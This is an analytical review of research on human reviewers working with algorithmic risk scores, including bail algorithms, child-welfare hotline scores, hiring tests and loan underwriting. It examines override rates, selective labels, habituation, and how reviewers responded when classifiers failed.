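Child protection agencies in the United States must decide quickly which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a risk score for these decisions in a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. A team of about five social workers discussed each report. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, while for the other families the tool showed no score. The score predicted the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20.

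The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard. It also didn't recommend a decision, so there are no overrides to count.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment. Average harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

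They also measured the tail, which they defined as the 1% of children with the most harm across the whole trial, all at least 2.6 standard deviations above average. The typical child in this group had an urgent hospital visit every three months. About 0.6% of children ended up in this group with the score, compared with 1.5% without it, a fall of 60%. If the children who avoided the group had average harm, they would account for nearly half of the improvement in the overall average, and possibly much more.

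This is the most direct evidence in these trials that people working with an algorithm can reduce severe harm. But it rests on fewer than 50 children, and Grimon and Mills did not register the analysis in advance. It also measures the benefit of giving workers the score rather than the benefit of having them check it.

The teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, and seeing it didn't make them investigate high-scoring children more often. But they got better at choosing which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. Among children who scored 20 but whom the team decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.1 standard deviations above average with the score, compared with almost 0.6 without it (p = 0.07).

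Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which let them focus more on the new allegation. Meeting notes partly support this. Teams with the score wrote more about who lived in the home and what had changed recently. Most of the reduction in harm came from complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

Would the algorithm have done as well by itself? The law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, so the trial couldn't include an algorithm-only group. Grimon and Mills instead used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores:

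- **The team and the algorithm agree:** the child's actual hospital records give the outcome.
- **Only the team would investigate:** they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- **Only the algorithm would investigate:** they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm, and tried a range of values.

The second assumption strongly favours the algorithm, because it treats the investigations that only the team chose as worthless. Still, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm did under this assumption, unless the assumed benefit was very large (above one standard deviation, about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not). Their advantage could have been due to chance. The workers therefore probably added something to the algorithm, but the trial doesn't show how much.

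The Colorado reviewers also knew the allegation, which the algorithm wasn't given. Many reviewers have no such extra information, and neither did the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. A bank whose reviewers see only the model's inputs has little reason to expect the Colorado result.

### Two equally good scores for one applicant

Some organisations hope that reviewers will look harder at a case if they can see that the model is uncertain about it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied a related question at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that rated each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models gave different ratings to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's rating the admissions officers saw.

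The officers saw one number and no sign that another model disagreed, so the experiment didn't test whether displaying uncertainty leads officers to scrutinise the right cases. Testing that would require showing some officers both ratings, or the size of the disagreement, and checking whether they spent longer on the doubtful applications and made better decisions on them.

The trial measures how much an arbitrary difference between models affects the decision. When the models disagreed, showing the higher rating raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions barely depended on which rating they saw, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point would be a relative increase of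 about a quarter. For rare decisions, a small effect in percentage points can still matter a good deal to the people affected.

A small effect is also weak evidence of oversight. The officers may have recognised that the rating was imprecise or largely ignored it. An officer who ignores the rating avoids its errors but also gains nothing when it is right. Lee and colleagues say that their result doesn't show the officers were performing oversight. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't provide a catch rate.

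A bank could also use this method. If it had two equally accurate credit models, it could randomly vary which model's score its reviewers see and measure how much they rely on the score, without planting any errors. Because the bank later sees how its loans turn out, it could also check whether reviewers are more easily swayed on the loans that go on to cause large losses.

### What changes with repeated use

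A reviewer's first week with a classifier may be a poor guide to her second year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They separate the effect of assistance into two parts:

full effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

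The *immediate effect* is the change when someone first gets the algorithm's help. The *habituation effect* is the further change from having had that help on all earlier cases. If assistance at first prevents 5 errors per 1,000 cases, but growing complacency later adds 7, the full effect is 2 more errors per 1,000. A short trial could therefore show a benefit that later turns into harm. The reverse can happen if people need practice before the tool helps them.

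Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, the difference in unaided performance between someone who has had help for a period and someone who never had it. This matters when the software fails and the reviewer has to work alone. The evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely.

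Longer trials don't necessarily solve the problem. In many of them, the same person works with the algorithm on some cases and without it on others, so she never gets as used to it as she would in a service that always uses it. Suppose, in a made-up example based on Wang and Baiocchi's model of automation bias, that a reviewer working alone would reach the algorithm's answer 60% of the time, whether or not it is right. Seeing the answer raises that rate by 10 percentage points. Habit raises it by as much as 20 more, in proportion to the share of recent cases on which she used the algorithm.

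If a reviewer has the machine's help on half her cases during the trial, she agrees with it on 80% of those cases. Once she has help on every case, she agrees with it 90% of the time. With only two categories, she catches every machine error she disagrees with, so the trial would measure a catch rate of 20%, but the service would get 10%.

In the MASAI trial, the same radiologists read examinations for both groups. They rolled a dice before each session to decide which group's examinations to read, so they used AI in only about half their sessions. Any change in their unaided reading would also affect the control group.

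The gap in detection rates widened during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The results for the whole trial imply rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. This would explain the rise in the AI group but not the fall in the control group. A loss of unaided skill could explain the fall, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

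Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design to separate these effects. Some reviewers would have the algorithm throughout the trial, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it at different times. This design needs at least two reviewers for every time period, and far more for precise estimates. With MASAI's 16 radiologists, the trial could have covered at most eight periods, with one radiologist on each schedule.

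## Studies of overrides in ordinary operation

Few organisations will run a trial that leaves some decisions to the software alone, but many keep records of when their reviewers overrode it. Researchers can use these records to compare reviewers with the software across many decisions made under normal conditions. The comparison is difficult because a reviewer's decision often determines whether anyone finds out if it was right.

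### The missing outcomes

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions, made in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or getting arrested again before the trial, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges saw the scores and could override the recommendation for any reason, which they did in 18% of cases. The misconduct rates below are calculated from the study's averages.

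| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Share of cases | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 74% | 14% |
| Release | Detain | 10% | not observed |
| Detain | Release | 9% | 29% |
| Detain | Detain | 7% | not observed |

Court records show what people did after a judge released them against the algorithm's advice, but nobody learns what people detained against its advice would have done if released. More than half of the overrides are detentions, so we can't count how many overrides were wrong or compare that number with the break-even override rate. This is the *selective labels* problem, which lenders also face with the loans they refuse and employers with the applicants they reject.

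Researchers can't simply assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because a judge may have detained someone after reading that he had threatened a witness, which the score ignores. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that such information makes it even harder to work out how detained defendants would have behaved. Without any assumption about them, the bail records barely narrow the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. That share could be as low as zero, if all the detained defendants would have misbehaved, or as high as 98%, if all of them would have behaved well.

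Even overrides with a known outcome are hard to classify as right or wrong. People released against the algorithm's advice misbehaved at twice the usual rate, but 71% of them did not misbehave. Whether it was a mistake to release them depends on how much risk the court is willing to accept. A lenient judge will override more detention recommendations than a strict one, even if both agree with the algorithm about who is riskier.

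### An algorithm with the judge's own release rate

To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of her defendants, the comparison releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of her discretion is

misconduct rate of the people she releases − misconduct rate of the people the algorithm would release.

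A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but wants to release fewer people gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means she chose worse than the algorithm.

The court records contain the first rate but not the second, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges detained. The second rate equals the average risk of everyone below a certain score, and it could be measured from the cases of any judge who released all of those people. One judge's cases can stand in for the others' because the court sits around the clock and judges rotate through the shifts, so the defendants who come before different judges at a given time are alike on average.

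Most judges release almost all, but not all, defendants below the cut-off, so Angelova and colleagues extrapolate. They plot each judge's misconduct rate for these defendants against the share she released, fit a straight line, and extend it to a 100% release rate. For the group the algorithm recommended releasing, this gives an average risk of 13.8%. They repeat the calculation at other cut-offs to cover the judges' different release rates.

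The straight line is an assumption, but it extends only a short way beyond the data because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the most extreme possible outcomes for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The average misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rates. These figures reflect the net effect of a judge's good and bad overrides, so a judge among the 90% may still have made many good ones.

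The same numbers allow a rough estimate of the risk posed by the people whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice. If the whole low-risk group would misbehave 13.8% of the time, and the released part did so about 14.3% of the time, then the detained part would have done so about 10% of the time. This estimate could be off by 13 points either way, but even the top of that range is below 29%. In effect, the judges detained fairly safe people and released riskier ones instead.

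Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The algorithm was simple and added up points for things like age and prior arrests. When the researchers replaced it with a modern machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

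### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges persisted, with results in the first half of their cases correlating at 0.64 with results in the second half after allowing for chance. But the estimate for any one judge is noisy, so Angelova and colleagues compare two groups. They call a judge "low-skill" if she has at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm and "high-skill" otherwise, so the high-skill group includes some judges who probably do worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group as a whole lowered misconduct by 1.5 points, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

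The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded histories. Experience, gender and political affiliation didn't predict whether a judge was high-skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither helps much in predicting risk. They were also more willing to release people with warning signs that predict misconduct, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant posed a threat. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill group gave more weight to race, and the high-skill group gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

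Low-skill judges also reacted more to unrelated events, such as hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate didn't change. Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released hardly changed. The judges who became stricter after these cases therefore did not become more accurate.

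It's less clear what the high-skill judges knew. Judges usually decide before the hearing, from a written report. The researchers coded much of that report, but the coded information explains almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage. These judges may have noticed details that the researchers didn't code. They also imposed supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision prevents misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from choosing the right people to release. An organisation whose reviewers can only change a case's category probably wouldn't gain that part.

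### Hiring against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied a setting where the worst outcome is usually that a worker quits. Fifteen firms that employed people for simple, repetitive service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs, introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Hiring managers were supposed to consider the rating but could hire anyone they preferred.

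Hoffman and colleagues measured how long each person stayed in the job. This mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training and the typical worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers estimate that it lengthened job tenure by about 25%.

They then measured how often each manager overruled the test. An *exception* is a pair of applicants in the same pool where the manager hired the one with the worse rating and not the other. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the highest number possible for that pool. Suppose a manager fills three jobs from ten green and five yellow applicants. If she hires two greens and one yellow, she has passed over eight greens for the yellow, which makes eight exceptions. The maximum is 30, from hiring three yellows, so her rate is 27%. The average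 rate across pools was 22%.

Managers who overruled the test more frequently made worse hires, which suggests that they did not overrule it only when they knew something useful. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time than those hired by other managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also lengthened tenure less where managers often overruled it, by about 9% at locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, compared with about 26% at locations with an average rate.

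Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Some were hired in a later month, which allows a partial check. Greens and yellows first passed over for a red stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red, respectively. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, which could be chance. These late hires may not be typical of rejected applicants, since they were still available and someone eventually chose to hire them.

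This evidence is weaker than the bail study's, because no one assigned applicants to managers at random and the firms' data didn't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after the greens turned down offers therefore appears to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results from pools with enough greens to fill every job, where this should happen less. The study also compares managers with one another, so it doesn't show whether a careful manager's occasional exception is a good idea.

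### LendingClub's income checks

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, reach a more favourable conclusion about reviewers. They used 2007 to 2020 loan data from LendingClub, an American online lender whose software sets each borrower's interest rate. Staff verified some borrowers' details, and Woo and colleagues treat this verification as human review of the software's decision.

One study compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the size of the increase predicted who would default, even after accounting for the software's rate.

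But a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so the increase could have caused the defaults it seemed to predict. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding as an *instrument*, meaning something that changes the interest rate for reasons unrelated to a particular borrower's risk. If high rates cause defaults, loans whose rates rose because of the shock should default more often. Woo and colleagues conclude that the human adjustments mostly identified risky borrowers and did little to cause defaults. This conclusion depends on the shock affecting defaults only through interest rates, and would be misleading if the shock also changed who applied for loans.

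Woo and colleagues explain the higher rates with a model in which the reviewer loses more by charging a risky borrower too little than by charging a safe one too much. Suppose, as a simple version, that she loses three times as much from each point of undercharging as from each point of overcharging. She should then pick a rate that she thinks is 75% likely to be high enough. If she believes the right rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 14%, she charges 13%, although her best guess is 12%. She would therefore raise rates whenever she felt unsure, even if she had no new information. The model fits the results, but other explanations would too. For example, rates would also rise if verification turned up more bad news than good.

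The study's weak point is its claim that LendingClub chose borrowers for verification at random. According to LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, the company verified 69.6% of the loans it issued and mainly targeted those with warning signs. The page lists four reasons for verification, which include random selection, suspected fraud and stated incomes that look too high for the borrower's job. Two borrowers with identical credit profiles could differ in these respects, so the higher rate might reflect the warning sign that triggered the check rather than the reviewer's judgement.

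Verification also removes people from the data. Harvard D3, a research institute, cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification didn't get through it. We see defaults only for the half who did, so the study may miss much of what verification achieved.

Woo and colleagues argue that the reviewers had the same information as the software and processed it differently. But LendingClub describes asking borrowers for payslips and tax forms, which would have given reviewers information the software lacked. If the documents produced the improvement, the result supports collecting them but provides little evidence about whether it helps to ask people to second-guess a score.

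### Information, feedback and incentives

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied loan officers at a small-business lender who made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, which doesn't fit in a database field, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

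Private information seems to be necessary for good overrides, but it isn't enough. All 62 bail judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm. A bank that gives its reviewers extra documents should therefore check whether their decisions improve.

The case for feedback is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice their mistakes. A bail judge usually doesn't handle the new case when someone she released is arrested again. She also never learns that a person she detained would have behaved well, because that person wasn't released. Any feedback she gets will therefore be about people she shouldn't have released, which could push her towards detaining more. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the people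 they released who went on to misbehave, but this wouldn't correct that imbalance.

Incentives may also explain why reviewers follow a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions in borderline cases rose by 30–40%. Albright thinks the recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. For example, a judge might expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had recommended it. The judge would then follow a mistaken recommendation to release as readily as a sound one.

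### Judges with other aims

The judges may have had aims other than minimising misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, note that judges may also weigh deterrence or retribution. A judge who detains people to punish them will look bad at predicting misconduct, even if she is good at it.

Angelova and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct in bail decisions. An override made for another reason therefore departs from the judge's job, even if it isn't a failure of prediction. This reasoning wouldn't apply to sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims.

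Because judges could care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, the researchers also counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, and the results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Low-skill judges also didn't seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally.

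The cost-weighted check understates the harm of the most serious crimes, which matters for tail risk. It assigns each kind of misconduct the lowest available cost, so every crime against a person, even murder, counts as an assault. Angelova and colleagues did this to keep their estimate of the savings conservative. But a judge who accepts more missed court dates to prevent a few killings is credited only with preventing assaults.

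The researchers estimate that automating the decisions at the judges' existing release rates would save $2.8 million a year in misconduct costs. If we value a life at $10 million, the judges would cancel that saving by preventing one more killing than the algorithm every three and a half years. Nothing in the study suggests that they did. The results for violent arrests make it less likely, but those results give murder the same weight as minor assault.

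More detailed costs wouldn't solve this, because severe outcomes are too rare. Suppose one released defendant in 5,000 went on to kill someone. The study would contain about six such cases across 62 judges, too few to fit a useful line through the judges' rates. The other studies have the same limitation. Job tenure doesn't identify the rare employee who steals customers' data, and average defaults at LendingClub and the car lender reveal little about either lender's worst years. These averages also come from periods when the software was working as intended, whereas the next section covers child-welfare scores that were faulty.

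## Studies of reviewers when the classifier breaks down

A classifier breakdown is the best natural test of whether human review protects against large losses. A good classifier normally makes few errors, and often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. When a software fault or a sudden change in the world makes it fail, it makes many errors at once from a common cause, and the reviewers don't know that anyone will study their response. Sometimes researchers can also work out the correct outputs and see what difference the reviewers made.

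Cases in which reviewers worked with a failing classifier are rarely public. The two best-documented ones come from a child abuse hotline whose software displayed faulty risk scores and from the American car loan market during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### A hotline with faulty risk scores

In August 2016, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. One statistical model estimates the chance that a child will end up in care, and a second estimates the chance of another call about the same child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the family. If a child's score for ending up in care is 18 or more, the software also flags the family for a "mandatory" investigation, which the worker can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

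The software looked up each family in the county's records during the call, but a fault made some queries return zero. A family with a long history could therefore appear to have little or none. The county later recalculated the scores, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) had data on both the score that workers saw and the score they should have seen.

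The same team published a fuller analysis two years later (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). It covers 10,946 calls up to December 2017. The displayed score was too low for 53% of them, too high for 24% and correct for the rest. Most errors were small, and only about 10% of scores were off by more than five points. But the fault removed most of the flags:

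| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Family should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Family should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they did not:

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
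| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| Flag shown | 66% |
| Flag shown by mistake | 57% |
| Flag due, whether or not it appeared | 71% |

The last row is the most relevant to severe errors. Workers investigated these high-risk families about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when the score for ending up in care was more than 12 points too low.

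### Why the workers resisted the low scores

The fault didn't affect the allegations the workers heard or the family histories they could look up in the county's records. They also had time to look. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) gives an average of 25 to 35 minutes per call, including the report. Many had done the job before the score existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether newer staff would cope as well. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made a difference.

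Workers could have produced the 71% without noticing any errors, so it isn't a catch rate. Before the county introduced the tool, they already investigated 58% of families who would have qualified for a flag. A worker who ignored the score and read the file would have done well too. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. Allegheny's workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it completely, but low reliance could explain part of their resistance.

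The families with faulty scores also differed from the others. Among families with the same *correct* score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 70% higher odds of an investigation than those whose displayed score was right. If reviewers had corrected the fault perfectly, the odds would only have been equal. The extra investigations suggest that these families were riskier in ways that even the correct score missed. Fogliato and colleagues found signs of this in what investigators did next, but they couldn't separate the fault's effect from these differences because they couldn't reproduce the fault.

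The study gives little evidence about false alarms because only 41 families were flagged by mistake. The gap between 57% and 66% in the table could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues found a hint that mistaken flags led to unnecessary investigations, which would make sense if workers preferred not to ask a supervisor for approval. A fault that raised scores might therefore have led to worse results.

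Evidence from sentencing also suggests that whether reviewers correct an error depends on its direction. Bushway, Owens and Piehl's *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012) examines arithmetic mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. For violent crimes, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. They showed no such asymmetry for property and drug crimes, which are simpler and more common. Parole boards, acting as a second safeguard, later offset most of the remaining effect on time served.

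The workers' disagreement with the scores didn't lead anyone at the hotline to raise a warning. Cheng and Chouldechova report that the workers were unaware of the fault, which lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. The earlier example of a repeated fault was based on the assumption that the organisation would switch off the classifier once a reviewer noticed a problem. In Allegheny, a worker who disagreed with a low score had no obvious reason to suspect a fault, since any risk score is sometimes wrong. The screen didn't show the inputs behind the score. Fogliato and colleagues think showing them might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

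### What happened to the children

After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers who took the calls were right to send someone to investigate.

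Opening a case is another official's judgement, though, and doesn't measure harm to a child. The selective labels problem arises again for families whom the county didn't investigate, so the study can't show how many children came to harm because a worker accepted a low score. The study also leaves out calls about bodily injury and sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate, so workers had no discretion over many of the most serious allegations.

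The study is good evidence that people with independent information can resist a widespread fault, but it doesn't provide a percentage for a risk model. A rule that investigated only flagged families would have missed 69% of those who should have been flagged, but comparing the workers with that rule would overstate how much they helped. The county investigated more than half of all calls, and software selecting the same share by itself would also have picked up many families with a missing flag but a fairly high score.

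### Car loans before and after the pandemic

The software in Allegheny used the wrong inputs. In March 2020, lenders faced a different kind of breakdown, in which the inputs could be accurate but no longer meant the same thing. A credit score built on years of steady employment predicts repayment less reliably when the borrower's industry has just shut down.

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tested whether human underwriters coped better than software. The data cover loans that lenders bundle and sell to investors, and show whether a person or a program approved each one. Lenders send riskier applications to people, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the chance of automation jumps, and found three, all at the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. At Nissan, the chance rises by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen,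 it rises by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700.

Borrowers just above and below a cut-off should be much alike, so a jump in defaults there would point to automation as the cause. Suppose crossing the cut-off raises the chance of automation by 8 percentage points and the default rate by 0.4 points. If crossing it affects defaults only through automation, then automation raised the default rate of the loans that switched by 5 points (0.4 / 0.08). Khoei applied this method to 179,968 loans made between 2018 and 2022 and compared those made before and after the pandemic began. The table shows the results in percentage points, with intervals calculated from the reported t-values.

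| Default within | Automated minus human, before | Change after the pandemic began | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | +3.6 | −0.7 to 7.9 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | +9.1 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 36 months | 1.6 | +14.3 | 2.5 to 26.1 |

None of the differences before the pandemic is statistically significant. Khoei considers this consistent with the lending experiment described earlier, where the algorithm's advantage came mostly from riskier borrowers. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that people and software did equally well. At 24 months, the uncertainty is about 8 points either way.

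Khoei also compared lenders that automate everything with lenders that use both people and software. After the pandemic began, the rate of default within 12 months rose by 1.2 points at the fully automated lenders relative to the others. The relative rise was largest among borrowers with low credit scores.

### Smaller loans and too few underwriters

Khoei thinks the underwriters protected lenders partly by offering more cautious terms. Compared with human-approved loans, automated loans became larger, both in dollars and relative to the value of the car. Their terms also became longer, but this could be due to chance. Khoei suggests that underwriters expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries and discounted credit scores that relief programmes had temporarily inflated. The data don't include the underwriters' reasons, so this explanation is an interpretation.

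These changes are so large that they are hard to believe. The estimates imply that the loan-to-value ratio of automated loans rose by 57 points relative to human-approved loans, when the average ratio in the sample is 102%. Interest rates on automated loans also rose by 3.3 points relative to human-approved loans, though that estimate is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Khoei notes that higher rates may have caused some of the defaults.

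Khoei reports that lenders shifted only 2.6 percentage points of their loans to people, less than would be expected if people were safer. Khoei gives two reasons: existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take a long time to hire and train, especially in a pandemic. At the lenders that used both methods, people had approved about 24% of loans, so a shift of 2.6 points would increase their work by roughly 11%, and taking over every loan would quadruple it.

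Even this small shift is doubtful. The results table labels the 2.6 points as a fall in automation at *fully automated* lenders relative to mixed ones. Fully automated lenders have no underwriters to move loans to, so if the label is right, the mixed lenders must have automated more. Khoei's averages for Nissan and Volkswagen also suggest an increase, since they imply that automation near the cut-offs rose from about 28% of loans to 41%. Either way, lenders made no large move towards human review when it was supposedly most valuable.

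Lenders can also stop using the model. In *Models behaving badly* (Review of Finance), Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz studied online lenders to small businesses in March 2020. These lenders relied entirely on statistical models and hard data, and many cut back or halted lending when they could no longer trust the models. Lending less limits losses without reviewers, but it also turns away good borrowers. Allegheny's hotline couldn't have stopped answering calls, although it could have hidden the score.

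### Problems with the loan estimates

Khoei's averages imply that the share of loans near the cut-offs defaulting within 24 months fell from about 2.1% for those made before the pandemic to about 0.6% for those made afterwards. Automated loans therefore did worse *relative to* human-approved ones in a period when lenders lost less than usual on new loans. This makes the result a poor test of review in a year of severe losses.

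The fall in defaults could also have produced the result by itself. Before the pandemic, 1.8% of borrowers above the cut-offs defaulted within 24 months, compared with 2.5% of those below, as one would expect from their credit scores. If defaults then fell by the same proportion on both sides, the gap would shrink from 0.7 points to about 0.2. Khoei's formula doesn't allow the relationship between credit scores and defaults to change after the pandemic began, so its estimate of automation's effect would include this half-point change. Dividing that change by the jump in automation at the cut-offs, which Khoei estimates at 8.4 points before the pandemic and 5.6 afterwards, gives an apparent effect of 6 to 9 points, compared with the reported 9.1.

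This is a rough calculation from published averages and doesn't prove that the result is wrong. Khoei could check it by letting that relationship differ between the two periods. The comparison between lenders has a similar weakness. Mixed lenders had more room to improve because they started with a much higher 12-month default rate (2.5%, against 0.4% at fully automated lenders). If defaults had halved everywhere, the fully automated lenders would appear to have got worse by about one percentage point relative to the mixed lenders. Khoei adjusts for borrowers' credit scores and incomes, which should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

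Even if the estimates are right, they don't give a catch rate. Like the earlier lending experiment, the study compares people with software instead of testing how well people review the software's decisions. At these lenders, the software approves or rejects the clear cases and refers the rest to an analyst, who decides independently without seeing all the factors behind the software's recommendation. A reviewer who saw an automated approval might have been less cautious.

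The main estimates also apply only to borrowers with scores near 660, 700 and 720, and only to those whose treatment depended on which side of the cut-off they fell on. They do not directly cover the riskiest borrowers, who matter most for a lender's worst losses.

Finally, the study covers many loans but only one pandemic, so its confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the effect of this shock, and the next one could have a different effect. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, found that car loan defaults became less sensitive to unemployment in both the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 recession. A model trained on the earlier relationship would have predicted too many defaults for a given rise in unemployment. It would therefore have been too strict, whereas the models Khoei describes were too lenient. Underwriters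 who tighten terms in every crisis would improve decisions when the model is too lenient but worsen them when it is too strict.

### Review capacity during a breakdown

The hotline workers had about half an hour for every call, and the fault gave them no extra work. Many organisations have people review only a fraction of cases, and a breakdown can greatly increase the number that need attention.

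Suppose a team can read 1,000 cases a day. On an ordinary day the classifier refers 800 cases, 20 of them wrong, and the team corrects 12, a catch rate of 60%. Then a fault makes it refer 4,000 cases, 1,000 of them wrong, and any case the team doesn't reach keeps the classifier's output. If the team picks 1,000 cases at random, this is what happens:

| On the day of the fault | Errors corrected | Errors left |
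|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the ordinary catch rate | 600 | 400 |
| Team reads a quarter, catches 60% of the errors it reads | 150 | 850 |
| Team reads a quarter, catches 95% of the errors it reads | 238 | 762 |
| Team reads everything, catches 95% | 950 | 50 |

The third row covers the case where errors are easier to spot in a breakdown because they are so glaring. Most still get through because nobody reads the cases they are in. The team could try to read all 4,000 cases in a quarter of the usual time, but Fogliato and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. A hotline worker with seven minutes per call might never open the family's records.

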